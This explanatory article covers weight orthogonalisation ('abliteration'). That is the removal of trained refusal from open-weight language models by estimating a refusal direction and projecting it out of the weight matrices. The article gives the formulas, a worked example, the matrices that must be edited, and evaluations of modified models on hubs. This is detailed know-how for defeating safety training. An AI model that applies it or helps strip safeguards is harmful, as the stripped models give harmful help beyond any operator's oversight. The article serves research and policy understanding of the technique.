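# Removing refusal from open-weight language models by weight orthogonalisation, and the distribution of the modified models

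## Open weights, trained refusal and the ways it is removed

Weight orthogonalisation, popularly called abliteration, is a way of editing a language model so that it refuses far fewer requests. Most developers train their models to decline some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. In 2024 researchers found that in many of these models refusal depends on a single direction in the vectors that the model computes with. Anyone who has the model's files can change the weights, which are the numbers stored in them, so that the model can no longer represent that direction. They can then publish the edited model as an ordinary model file for others to copy.

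People can remove refusal from a model and distribute the modified version because some developers publish their models' weights, and the refusal they train into a model is encoded in those weights.

### What a download gives away

Weights are the numbers that determine a model's output for a given input. Training sets their values using a vast number of examples, so they hold what the model has learned. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, compares them to a machine's knobs and dials, though a current model has billions of them and nobody sets them by hand.

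An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that other people can download, run and alter. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send and receive text through a web page or an interface for other programs (an API). Open-weight models are often loosely called "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and some attach licence restrictions, as Meta does with its Llama models. People can still remove refusal from these models, because doing so requires only the weights.

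People mostly get model files from a model hub, a website or registry where anyone can publish and download them. Hugging Face, among the most popular, hosted over 700,000 language models by June 2024, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). It also hosts training datasets. Each model has a page that is supposed to describe what it does, what data went into it and which earlier model it derives from, but uploaders often leave these pages incomplete.

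Many models on a hub are derivatives, made by training a published model further, merging it with another, or quantising it. Quantising stores a model at lower numerical precision, so that it needs less memory and can run on a home computer. Some accounts, known as redistributors, repackage models that others have modified. In 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models stripped of their refusals, these repackaged copies outnumber the originals by more than two to one.

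Users who have a model's weights can run it on their own machines or rented ones without sharing any data with the developer, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in its 2024 report on widely available weights. This benefits a hospital or bank with confidential records, but it also leaves the developer with no log of requests to inspect and no account to suspend.

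A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which was being downloaded over three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but users have to choose to adopt it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw weights it has already released.

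Although the release of model weights is irreversible, access to them can still be limited to some extent. A hub can delete a file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions. Deletion does little to stop someone who already has a copy or can find one elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server from which a file could be removed. The largest models need hardware that few individuals own, so their users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, where legal demands are easier to enforce.

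### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pre-training, by far the more expensive stage, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. It can then continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Post-training teaches it to do both. Part of post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, in this case examples of how an assistant should respond. Another part is often reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and their judgements serve as a reward signal that makes the kinds of answers they preferred more likely.

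Developers use these methods to make a model help with harmless requests and decline harmful ones. Refusal here means a trained response in which the model declines a request. Researchers usually report the compliance rate, which is the share of test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Trained models still answer some harmful requests, and users complain that they refuse harmless ones.

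The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, observed that fine-tuning makes models less likely to follow harmful instructions but has largely failed to remove the underlying capabilities. A model that refuses to explain a procedure may therefore still have the explanation in its weights, in which case whoever removes the refusal need not teach the model anything. Removing refusal does not supply material the model never learned, so much of the later argument about how dangerous modified models are depends on what the original model had learned.

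Trained refusal is only one of the safeguards on a typical hosted service. The operator can also run separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. It can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation, and it can suspend accounts. These measures are outside the model, and the operator controls them because it controls the server.

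Developers can also publish filters alongside open weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for a user to disable. The user can run the model without the filters or the system prompt. The refusal trained into the weights still comes with the download, and makers of modified models try to remove it. The comparison between open and closed models therefore depends less on how well each has learned to refuse than on what other safeguards remain when refusal fails.

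### Refusal as a direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer multiplies these vectors by matrices of weights, with some further operations in between, and adds the result to the vectors it received. The next layer does the same to the updated vectors. After the last layer, the model converts them into probabilities for the next token.

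The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. A layer can add only what its matrices can produce.

Researchers widely suspect that language models represent concepts as directions in the residual stream. On this view, how far the stream extends along a direction indicates how strongly a feature is present, such as positive sentiment or the use of a certain language. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that appeared to control refusal. When they removed the stream's component along that direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful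 requests. When they added the direction during harmless requests, the models refused those too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

The second experiment matters as much as the first because many kinds of damage might stop a model from refusing, but damage is unlikely to make it refuse a question about yoga. The 13 models also came from developers who had trained refusal by different methods, so the result is less likely to be specific to one company's method. These findings do not show that refusal consists only of this direction, or that later models will necessarily share the property.

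The refusal direction is a direction in the residual stream whose presence leads the model to refuse. Directional ablation removes a vector's component along a direction while the model runs, so it must be applied on every run. Weight orthogonalisation makes the same change in the saved weights. It subtracts from each weight matrix its projection onto the direction, so that the matrix's outputs have no component along it.

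### Prompts, retraining and edits

The oldest and easiest way to get past refusal is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model fails to refuse, for instance by presenting it as part of a film script or a poem. Some prompts work across many requests. Software can also search for a string of text that defeats refusal of one particular request. Jailbreaking works on closed models too, and developers have not managed to prevent it. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts with refusal intact. The operator of a hosted service can also learn to recognise the technique.

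Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The same procedure that taught the model to refuse can teach it to comply, with different examples. Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of data that people use for this. One contains harmful material and trains the model to produce more of it. The other is an ordinary set of questions and answers with the refusals and moral caveats removed, so that the model sees only examples of answering.

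Removing trained refusal does not require a large budget. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the main results, most of them from 2023. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 of computing, by training a small number of parameters and freezing the rest. Yang and colleagues did the same with roughly a hundred examples. Zhan and colleagues removed the safety training of a closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service, so the weakness is not limited to open weights, though a company can monitor or withdraw such a service.

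Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal by accident. Qi and colleagues found this effect with benign data, and *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) cites the same pattern for data unrelated to safety. Somebody who adapts a model for customer service, for example, may end up with one that refuses less. The term "modified model" covers only open-weight models whose refusal somebody has deliberately removed or weakened.

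Weight orthogonalisation edits the weights directly, without retraining. Fine-tuning makes many small adjustments, each calculated to bring the model's answers closer to the training examples. Orthogonalisation requires an estimate of the refusal direction, then applies a fixed calculation to the weight matrices. Arditi and colleagues stress that it uses no examples of harmful answers. It can do less than fine-tuning, because it removes something from the model without adding new material or style.

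The difference between prompting and changing the weights matters more to the spread of these models than the difference between fine-tuning and editing. A prompt has to work again for every user in every conversation, whereas one person can fine-tune or edit a model once and everyone who downloads it gets a model that already complies. Tse and colleagues make this point about fine-tuned versions, and it applies equally to edited ones. They add that serving and fine-tuning the largest models still takes substantial computing power and skill. Editing avoids most of the computation that training requires, but users still need a machine that can run the model.

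### From "uncensored" models to abliteration

In 2023, before anyone had published a refusal direction, hobbyists were already releasing fine-tuned versions of open-weight models on model hubs under the label "uncensored". Some were trained on conversations with the refusals removed. *Malla* (January 2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that several of them used "uncensored" models, including models available on Hugging Face.

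Lin and colleagues apply "uncensored" to any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model in their collection, with over 19 million downloads, is a developer's own base model, which had no moderation mechanism to remove. A count of "uncensored" models can therefore differ greatly from a count of modified models.

Arditi and colleagues published their finding in 2024 and presented the weight edit as a simpler alternative to the previous year's fine-tuning attacks. The nickname "abliteration" caught on quickly, and Lin and colleagues cite an article dated 4 June 2024 that already has it in the title. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Ablation (artificial intelligence)*, the word combines "obliteration" with "ablation", the researchers' term for removing part of a system to see what that part did. People generally use it for both directional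 ablation and weight orthogonalisation when the aim is to remove refusal, but the models they download under that name have the change built into their weights.

Within two years, abliteration had overtaken the older methods, at least on Hugging Face, the largest platform. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, calls it the "standard recipe" behind popular uncensored models. WXXI News cites research from a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those whose safeguards were removed by other means. Some makers still use fine-tuning, and some combine it with abliteration.

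## How a direction is projected out of weight matrices

Weight orthogonalisation uses two operations from linear algebra. An average estimates the refusal direction, and a projection then removes that direction from everything the model's matrices can add to the residual stream.

### Estimating the direction

Arditi and colleagues estimate the direction by comparing two sets of requests, harmful ones that the model normally refuses and harmless ones that it normally answers. They run the model on every request and record the residual stream at a given point. They then average the recorded vectors in each set, which gives μ for the harmful requests and ν for the harmless ones. The estimate is μ − ν, which researchers call the difference in means.

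Averaging cancels much of the variation in length, wording and topic among the requests in each set, so μ − ν reflects the consistent differences between the two sets. A little over a hundred requests in each set were enough.

Suppose the residual stream had two coordinates instead of several thousand, and its average was (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction.

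A real model yields many candidate vectors because the calculation can be repeated at different layers and token positions. Arditi and colleagues test the candidates on further requests and choose one that stops refusals when removed and causes them when added. Removing it must also barely change the model's response to harmless requests. The search took about an hour for the largest models. They present the result as an existence proof and think that better ways of extracting the direction probably exist. Because their procedure selects a direction by its effect, it doesn't establish what the direction represents.

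### Removing the direction while the model runs

For a vector x and a unit vector r, the product rᵀx is a single number, which one gets by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. It measures how far x extends along r. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that much of r:

x' = x − r(rᵀx)

The new vector x' has no component along r, because rᵀx' = rᵀx − (rᵀr)(rᵀx), and rᵀr = 1 for a vector of length one. The part of x at right angles to r is unchanged.

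In the example, the harmful average (5, 6) extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 along r, and subtracting 7.8r leaves (0.32, −0.24). The harmless average (2, 2) extends 2.8 along r, and subtracting 2.8r also leaves (0.32, −0.24). The results match because the two averages differed only along r. Individual requests still differ, but the two sets now have the same average at that point in the model.

Arditi and colleagues apply the operation at every layer and to every token, because later layers could add the component back if it were removed only once.

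A cruder method subtracts the whole difference, (3, 4), from every vector. This moves the harmful average to (2, 2), where the harmless average was, but it also moves the harmless average to (−1, −2), where the model's activations do not normally lie. When Arditi and colleagues tried this, it stopped refusals about as well as ablation did, but the models generally became worse at predicting harmless text. Ablation removes only as much of r as each vector contains, so it tends to disturb harmless requests less.

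The projection still somewhat disturbs activations on harmless prompts. In the example, it moves their average along r from 2.8 to zero, which is not necessarily the neutral value. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) treat refusal as a linear function plus a constant, so its neutral point can lie elsewhere. Their method combines a projection with an added vector, and they report that it also works on models in which ablation alone produced incoherent text. Weight orthogonalisation, like ablation, always sets the component to zero.

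### Moving the change into the weights

Ablation at run time needs software that intervenes in every layer whenever the model processes a token. Arditi and colleagues showed that one change to the stored matrices has the same effect. Take a matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, and replace it with

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

Here rᵀW is a row of numbers, each measuring how far the corresponding column of W extends along r. The formula therefore performs directional ablation on every column. A matrix's output is a weighted sum of its columns, so if no column extends along r, the output cannot extend along r either.

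To see why this equals ablation at every step, follow the stream through a single addition. Let x be the stream beforehand and t the vector that enters the matrix, so that the stream afterwards is x + Wt. Ablating that sum gives

(x + Wt) − rrᵀ(x + Wt) = [x − r(rᵀx)] + [W − r(rᵀW)]t

The second bracket is W'. If x already has no component along r, the first bracket is x, and the right-hand side becomes x + W't. Using the edited matrix gives exactly this sum without ablation.

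The argument requires x to start with no component along r. The stream begins with the token's initial vector, which comes from the embedding matrix, a table that assigns a vector to each token, so that table has to be edited too. None of the edited matrices that follow adds the component, so the stream stays without it through the last layer. The edit also has to cover the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks, the two main parts of each layer, and the table of position vectors if the model has one. Some models also add fixed vectors called biases, which need the same projection.

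The equivalence fails if the edit misses one of these matrices. Edited matrices add nothing along r, but they don't remove what an unedited matrix adds, so that contribution stays in the stream for later layers to use. Ablation at run time would erase it at the next step. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves a narrower equivalence, covering only what the attention and feed-forward blocks add. That version of the edit would leave in place any component along r in the token's initial vector.

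The proof holds however the model computes t, including through non-linear steps inside a layer. It assumes that the model adds the output of W directly to the residual stream. If the model first rescaled each coordinate of that output by a different factor, the result could again have a component along r.

W' has the same dimensions as W, so the edited model needs no more memory or running time than the original, as Wang and colleagues point out, and ordinary software can run it. People who download it can use it without knowing r, or even that someone has removed it. Editing the weights is equivalent to ablating r at run time, so Arditi and colleagues' measurements of run-time ablation also describe models with edited weights.

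### A worked example

Take r = (0.6, 0.8) again, and let

W = [[2, 0], [1, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The extents of the two columns along r are

rᵀW = (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) = (2, 0.8)

Multiplying the column r by this row gives the matrix to subtract:

r(rᵀW) = [[1.2, 0.48], [1.6, 0.64]]

W' = [[0.8, −0.48], [−0.6, 0.36]]

To check the result, multiply by r once more:

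rᵀW' = (0.48 − 0.48, −0.288 + 0.288) = (0, 0)

For any input t, the output's component along r is rᵀ(W't) = (rᵀW')t, which is zero because rᵀW' = 0. The prompt changes only t, so no prompt can make this matrix produce output along r.

For the input (1, 0), the edit keeps part of the output. The original matrix W gives (2, 1), and the edited matrix W' gives (0.8, −0.6), which is (2, 1) without its component along r. For the input (0.6, 1), W gives (1.2, 1.6), which is 2r, so W' gives (0, 0).

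Both columns of W' are multiples of (0.8, −0.6), so the edited matrix can produce outputs along only one line. Removing one dimension is a large loss for a two-dimensional stream but a small one for a stream with several thousand dimensions.

W' alone is not enough to reconstruct W, because the same edit turns many different matrices into W'. Adding r times any row of two numbers to W' gives one such matrix. In practice this hardly matters for an open-weight model, because anyone who wants the version that refuses can download the developer's original file.

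### A change of rank one

The edit subtracts the matrix r(rᵀW), which is a column multiplied by a row. All its columns are multiples of r and all its rows are multiples of rᵀW, so it has rank one. The changes therefore follow a single pattern, even when every entry changes, as all four do in the example. In a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, two lists of 4,000 numbers determine all 16 million changes. One list is r, which is the same for every matrix in the model. The other is rᵀW, which is calculated from r and W, so choosing r determines the full edit.

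Fine-tuning uses gradient training, which changes the weights through many small adjustments, whereas orthogonalisation calculates the new weights from a formula. The fine-tuned weights therefore depend on the training examples and how long the training ran. People often restrict fine-tuning to low-rank changes to save memory, so low rank alone does not distinguish it from orthogonalisation.

Arditi and colleagues compared the methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For the fine-tuning, they had to assemble 243 harmful requests with harmful answers, which they generated with another model. Both methods removed almost all refusals. Fine-tuning changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text more than ablation did on all three kinds of text measured, although on one the change was an improvement. The comparison used one fine-tuning run on one model, so it doesn't establish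 how large the difference usually is. They also estimate that editing a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5 in computing.

### Partial orthogonalisation

Wang and colleagues used the same mathematics to try to stop models from refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, while still refusing harmful requests. They averaged the model's activations over these harmless but harmful-looking requests, subtracted the average for plainly harmless requests, and called the result the false refusal vector.

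Ablating the false refusal vector from a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters eliminated mistaken refusals on the main test, but it also raised compliance with truly harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. The false refusal vector overlapped with the true refusal vector, so ablating the first also removed part of the second.

To separate them, Wang and colleagues projected one vector out of the other before ablating anything. If w is the false refusal vector and v is the unit vector for true refusal, they compute

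w' = w − λv(vᵀw)

With λ = 1, the formula removes the entire component of w along v. When w' was ablated instead of w, the model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, close to the original figure. Compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 14.8% to 65.6%, so about two fifths of the mistaken refusals on this test remained.

A smaller λ makes the orthogonalisation partial. By the formula, vᵀw' = (1 − λ)vᵀw, so at λ = 0.8 a fifth of the overlap remains, and ablating w' also weakens true refusal somewhat. Wang and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter model how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking. It refused at λ = 1, answered at 0.8 with a warning that this could harm the fish's health, and gave directions without a warning at 0.6. They argue that no clear line separates safe requests from unsafe ones, so they want the boundary to be adjustable.

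The coefficient changes which direction they ablate, but they still ablate that direction completely. They edit the weights as in the worked example, replacing r with w' scaled to length one. Putting the coefficient into the edit itself, as W − λr(rᵀW), would instead leave each matrix with a fraction 1 − λ of its original output along r.

The correction mattered more for some models than for others. As λ fell, compliance with harmful requests rose fairly quickly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and in two others of similar size. Compliance stayed low in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and Wang and colleagues infer that the vectors for true and false refusal were already well separated in that model.

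### What else the average contains

The overlap that Wang and colleagues had to remove comes from a general limitation of the difference in means. Averaging cancels random variation within each set of requests but keeps every consistent difference between the sets. Apart from whether the model refuses them, harmful and harmless requests tend to differ in subject, and researchers often draw them from different collections with different phrasing.

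Suppose that in the two-coordinate example the first coordinate tracked refusal and the second tracked whether a request was about crime. The difference (3, 4) would combine the two, so ablating it would weaken refusal but also damage the model's representation of crime, even when someone wants help with a detective story. Testing candidates on harmless requests rules out directions that do obvious damage of this kind, but it can't guarantee that the chosen direction represents only refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and that it may represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

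Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, provide evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. A chat model receives each request followed by fixed markers that show where its turn begins. Zhao and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the end of the request and at the end of the markers, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They focused on harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the vectors for answered harmful requests mostly lay closer to those for other harmful requests. By the end of the markers, they lay closer to those for harmless requests that the model had answered. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse.

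They also tested this by intervening on the model. After a harmless request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, to which the correct answer was no. Adding the harmfulness direction to the stream tended to change the model's answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. If the two directions represented the same thing, both should have pushed the answer the same way. The change to "yes" is the stronger evidence, because a model can also say "no" to decline.

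An edit that removes refusal may therefore leave a model's representation of harm largely in place. Zhao and colleagues found that this representation hardly changed in models they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, but this result may not carry over to orthogonalised weights.

There is also direct evidence that the averaged direction contains more than refusal requires. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient training to adjust a random vector until removing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them, with a penalty for any change in the answers to harmless requests. Ablating the resulting direction lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but the drop was about 40% smaller on average than when ablating the difference in means.

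### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues claim that a single direction mediates refusal. This could mean that removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, or that only one such direction exists. Their experiments support the first reading. They did not look for other directions with the same effect, and later researchers have found several.

Wollschläger and colleagues extended their search from single vectors to concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular basis vectors with non-negative coefficients. With two basis vectors, it is the quarter of a plane between them. They looked for cones in which every direction works as a refusal direction, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they examined from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The results were less reliable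 in higher dimensions, where more of the sampled directions had little effect. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones of higher dimension, perhaps because their residual streams have more room for distinct directions.

Two perpendicular directions, r and v, might still be parts of one mechanism. Ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged at that step, but later layers compute their contributions from the altered stream, and those contributions may contain less of r. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions in their models reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

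They therefore adopted a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating one does not change how strongly the other appears in the stream at any layer, as measured by the angle between that other direction and the stream. Several refusal directions were nearly independent of the averaged direction and of one another by this test. Each had a clearly greater effect than a random vector, though directions found later in the search tended to have smaller effects. Ablating several of them together had a greater effect than ablating one, as expected if they belong to separate mechanisms.

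It is harder to say how separate these directions are. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the help of the averaged direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A search of this kind could also, in principle, turn up directions that matter only when a researcher manipulates them. But ordinary input can affect at least one of the independent directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found strings of text that suppressed it when added to a harmful request, and these strings got past refusal 36% of the time.

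Removing one averaged direction mostly ends refusal, which is puzzling if refusal has several independent mechanisms. The directions that passed the stricter test remain in the residual stream after the averaged direction is removed, so if any of them could produce refusal on its own, the model should still refuse. Refusal may instead depend on several contributions together, so that removing a large one leaves the total too small. This conjecture would explain why removing any one of many directions can be enough to stop refusal.

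In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction, as a difference in means, for each of 11 categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories cover harmful requests as well as requests that are too vague to answer, that call for abilities the model lacks, or that treat it as human. In the model whose geometry they describe in detail, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are fairly similar across categories of risk, since those categories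 all concern safety.

Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. As the strength increased, they refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. One produced statements that the model is not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral objections or legal warnings. Joad and colleagues liken the shared effect to a single control knob. However, many of their tabulated results come from strengths at which the models refused nearly everything, and quite different directions could look alike there.

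When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing requests of that type but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal more broadly, which suggests that the categories share a substantial component. Joad and colleagues looked for that component with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an activation into a small number of features from a large learned set. They found a small group of features that recurred across the categories and many that appeared in only one or a few. They interpret the 11 directions as different mixtures of the shared features.

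These findings count against the idea that a model has only one refusal direction, but they explain why an edit based on a single direction can work so well. One averaged direction can capture much of what safety refusals have in common, while missing part of what makes a model decline a vague or impossible request. How far this holds for larger models is less clear. Arditi and colleagues' results extend to models with 72 billion parameters, but Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of that size and suggest that such models may have more redundant circuitry. Some developers are trying to create such redundancy by training models so that refusal depends on more of the network.

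## What the edit does to refusal and to ability

Orthogonalising a model's weights can independently change how often it refuses, whether it answers dangerous questions correctly, and how well it does at everything else. Most published figures cover only refusal. A model that never refuses may still answer dangerous questions wrongly. It may also have changed in ways that general tests don't cover, even if its scores on those tests stay the same.

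### Answering and knowing

The edit uses only the model's own weights and activations, so it adds no knowledge and can't teach the model a subject that the developer kept out of the training data. This fits evidence cited in the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that filtering harmful topics out of pre-training data can prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly.

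Removing refusal can still raise a model's score on a test of hazardous tasks, because a refusal earns no marks, but the gain may be small. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) summarises an experiment in which projecting out a single vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

A compliance rate does not measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose that one model answers all of 100 hazardous questions and gets 10 right, while another answers 40 and gets 36 right. The first has the higher compliance rate, but the second gives more than three times as many correct answers. The danger also depends on how much harm a correct answer could do and whether the user could easily have found it elsewhere.

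Researchers seldom check whether harmful answers are correct, partly because this takes expert knowledge. One way round the problem is to train a model to refuse harmless questions with known answers, get past the refusal, and mark what the model writes. Young cites work that used this method and found that jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%. That figure is a worst case for jailbreaks and doesn't measure the effect of weight orthogonalisation on accuracy. The work does show that a model can stop refusing and still give much worse answers than it is capable of.

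### The 2024 evaluations

Arditi and colleagues tested their 13 chat models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful instructions. The original models refused nearly all of them. After ablation, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers.

The researchers gave each response two scores. For the first, they searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and counted any response that contained one as a refusal. For the second, they used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. They needed both because a model can avoid the stock phrases without answering the request, for instance by writing nonsense.

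The edit largely removes a model's tendency to respond to harmful requests with refusal phrases. The model can still write a refusal sentence when somebody asks for one, so the edit does not simply block those phrases.

To compare the edit with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues ran six edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. HarmBench's own classifier judged whether each response had got past refusal, and the table shows the share that did.

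| Model | Original, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On the two smaller Qwen models, this single edit did about as well as an attack that searches for a separate string of text for every request. The Llama 2 results depend heavily on the system prompt. The edit appeared to have little effect on the 70-billion-parameter model when the developer's default prompt was included, but the edited model answered most of the requests without it. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content does not fully explain the difference between the two model families, which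 may respond differently to system prompts. Since anyone who runs a downloaded model can omit the prompt, the last column is the better guide to what a determined user would get.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are mainly a record of how the method performed when it was new.

### Modified models that people can download

Publicly distributed models may differ from those that researchers edit for an experiment. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 public models, chosen from 8,608 Hugging Face repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that safeguards had been removed. Sokhansanj picked from a range of model families, favouring large and recent models that would still run on high-end consumer hardware, and used five unmodified models as a comparison. The 20 include abliterated, fine-tuned and merged models, so their average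 does not measure the effect of weight orthogonalisation alone.

Each model received 50 unsafe requests, nearly all of them direct, with no attempt to trick the model. Another language model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided the well-known public collections because makers of modified models might have trained on them. GPT-5 sorted the responses into six categories. Full and partial answers counted as compliance, while errors and nonsense counted as refusals.

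On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2%. Compliance varied considerably within both groups, and one unmodified model complied with 39%. Size made no systematic difference, and a model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth. Some of the most compliant models combined abliteration with further fine-tuning, and the most compliant was a merge.

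10a Labs cites the same study for a compliance rate of 74.1%, but the published article gives 80.0% in both its abstract and its results. The lower figure may come from an earlier version.

The automated grading of whether a model complied looks reliable, since GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj's hand labels on 99.7% of 300 responses. But Sokhansanj also wrote the categories, and they record whether a model answered without measuring whether the answer was correct.

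The requests also differ greatly in how much harm an answer could do. Some, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, are unsafe only under Chinese regulations. A model that writes the poem gets the same credit for compliance as one that gives instructions for making an illegal drug. The results by category are more informative. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost nothing in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones, while compliance with requests for biased or stereotyped content rose least.

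A pilot test published in July 2026 focused on assistance with terrorism. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, about 90 per model. Twenty-three models were open-weight, including two modified ones, and four were closed. The testers worded each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no harmful purpose stated, and as a researcher's question. They graded one response to each version and did not follow up.

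Across the whole sample, the models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they first warned about the danger of the request or refused it, then supplied the content. The testers call this hedged compliance and don't count it as refusal. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that mentioned research. The two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The published summary gives no separate figures for their unmodified counterparts, so it doesn't show how much of their compliance is due to the modification.

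The testers went further than most in judging whether answers were useful. They ran automated web searches for the same requests and compared the results with the models' responses. By their count, around a third of all responses gave real help beyond what a search would return. Since 43% of responses were not outright refusals, about a tenth of the total neither refused outright nor gave that much help. This comparison comes closer to measuring danger than a compliance rate does, but the summary doesn't report it separately for the two modified models. The testers also warn that removing refusal can degrade a model's performance, but they base this on earlier research, not on the pilot.

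### What happens to other abilities

Arditi and colleagues compared edited models with their originals on four standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, ARC has school science questions, GSM8K has mathematical word problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

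| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Mathematics tests are a good way to detect hidden damage. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) explains that a model solves a word problem through a series of exact steps, so a small disturbance early on can lead to a wrong final answer. But the changes on GSM8K are small, and some scores rise while others fall.

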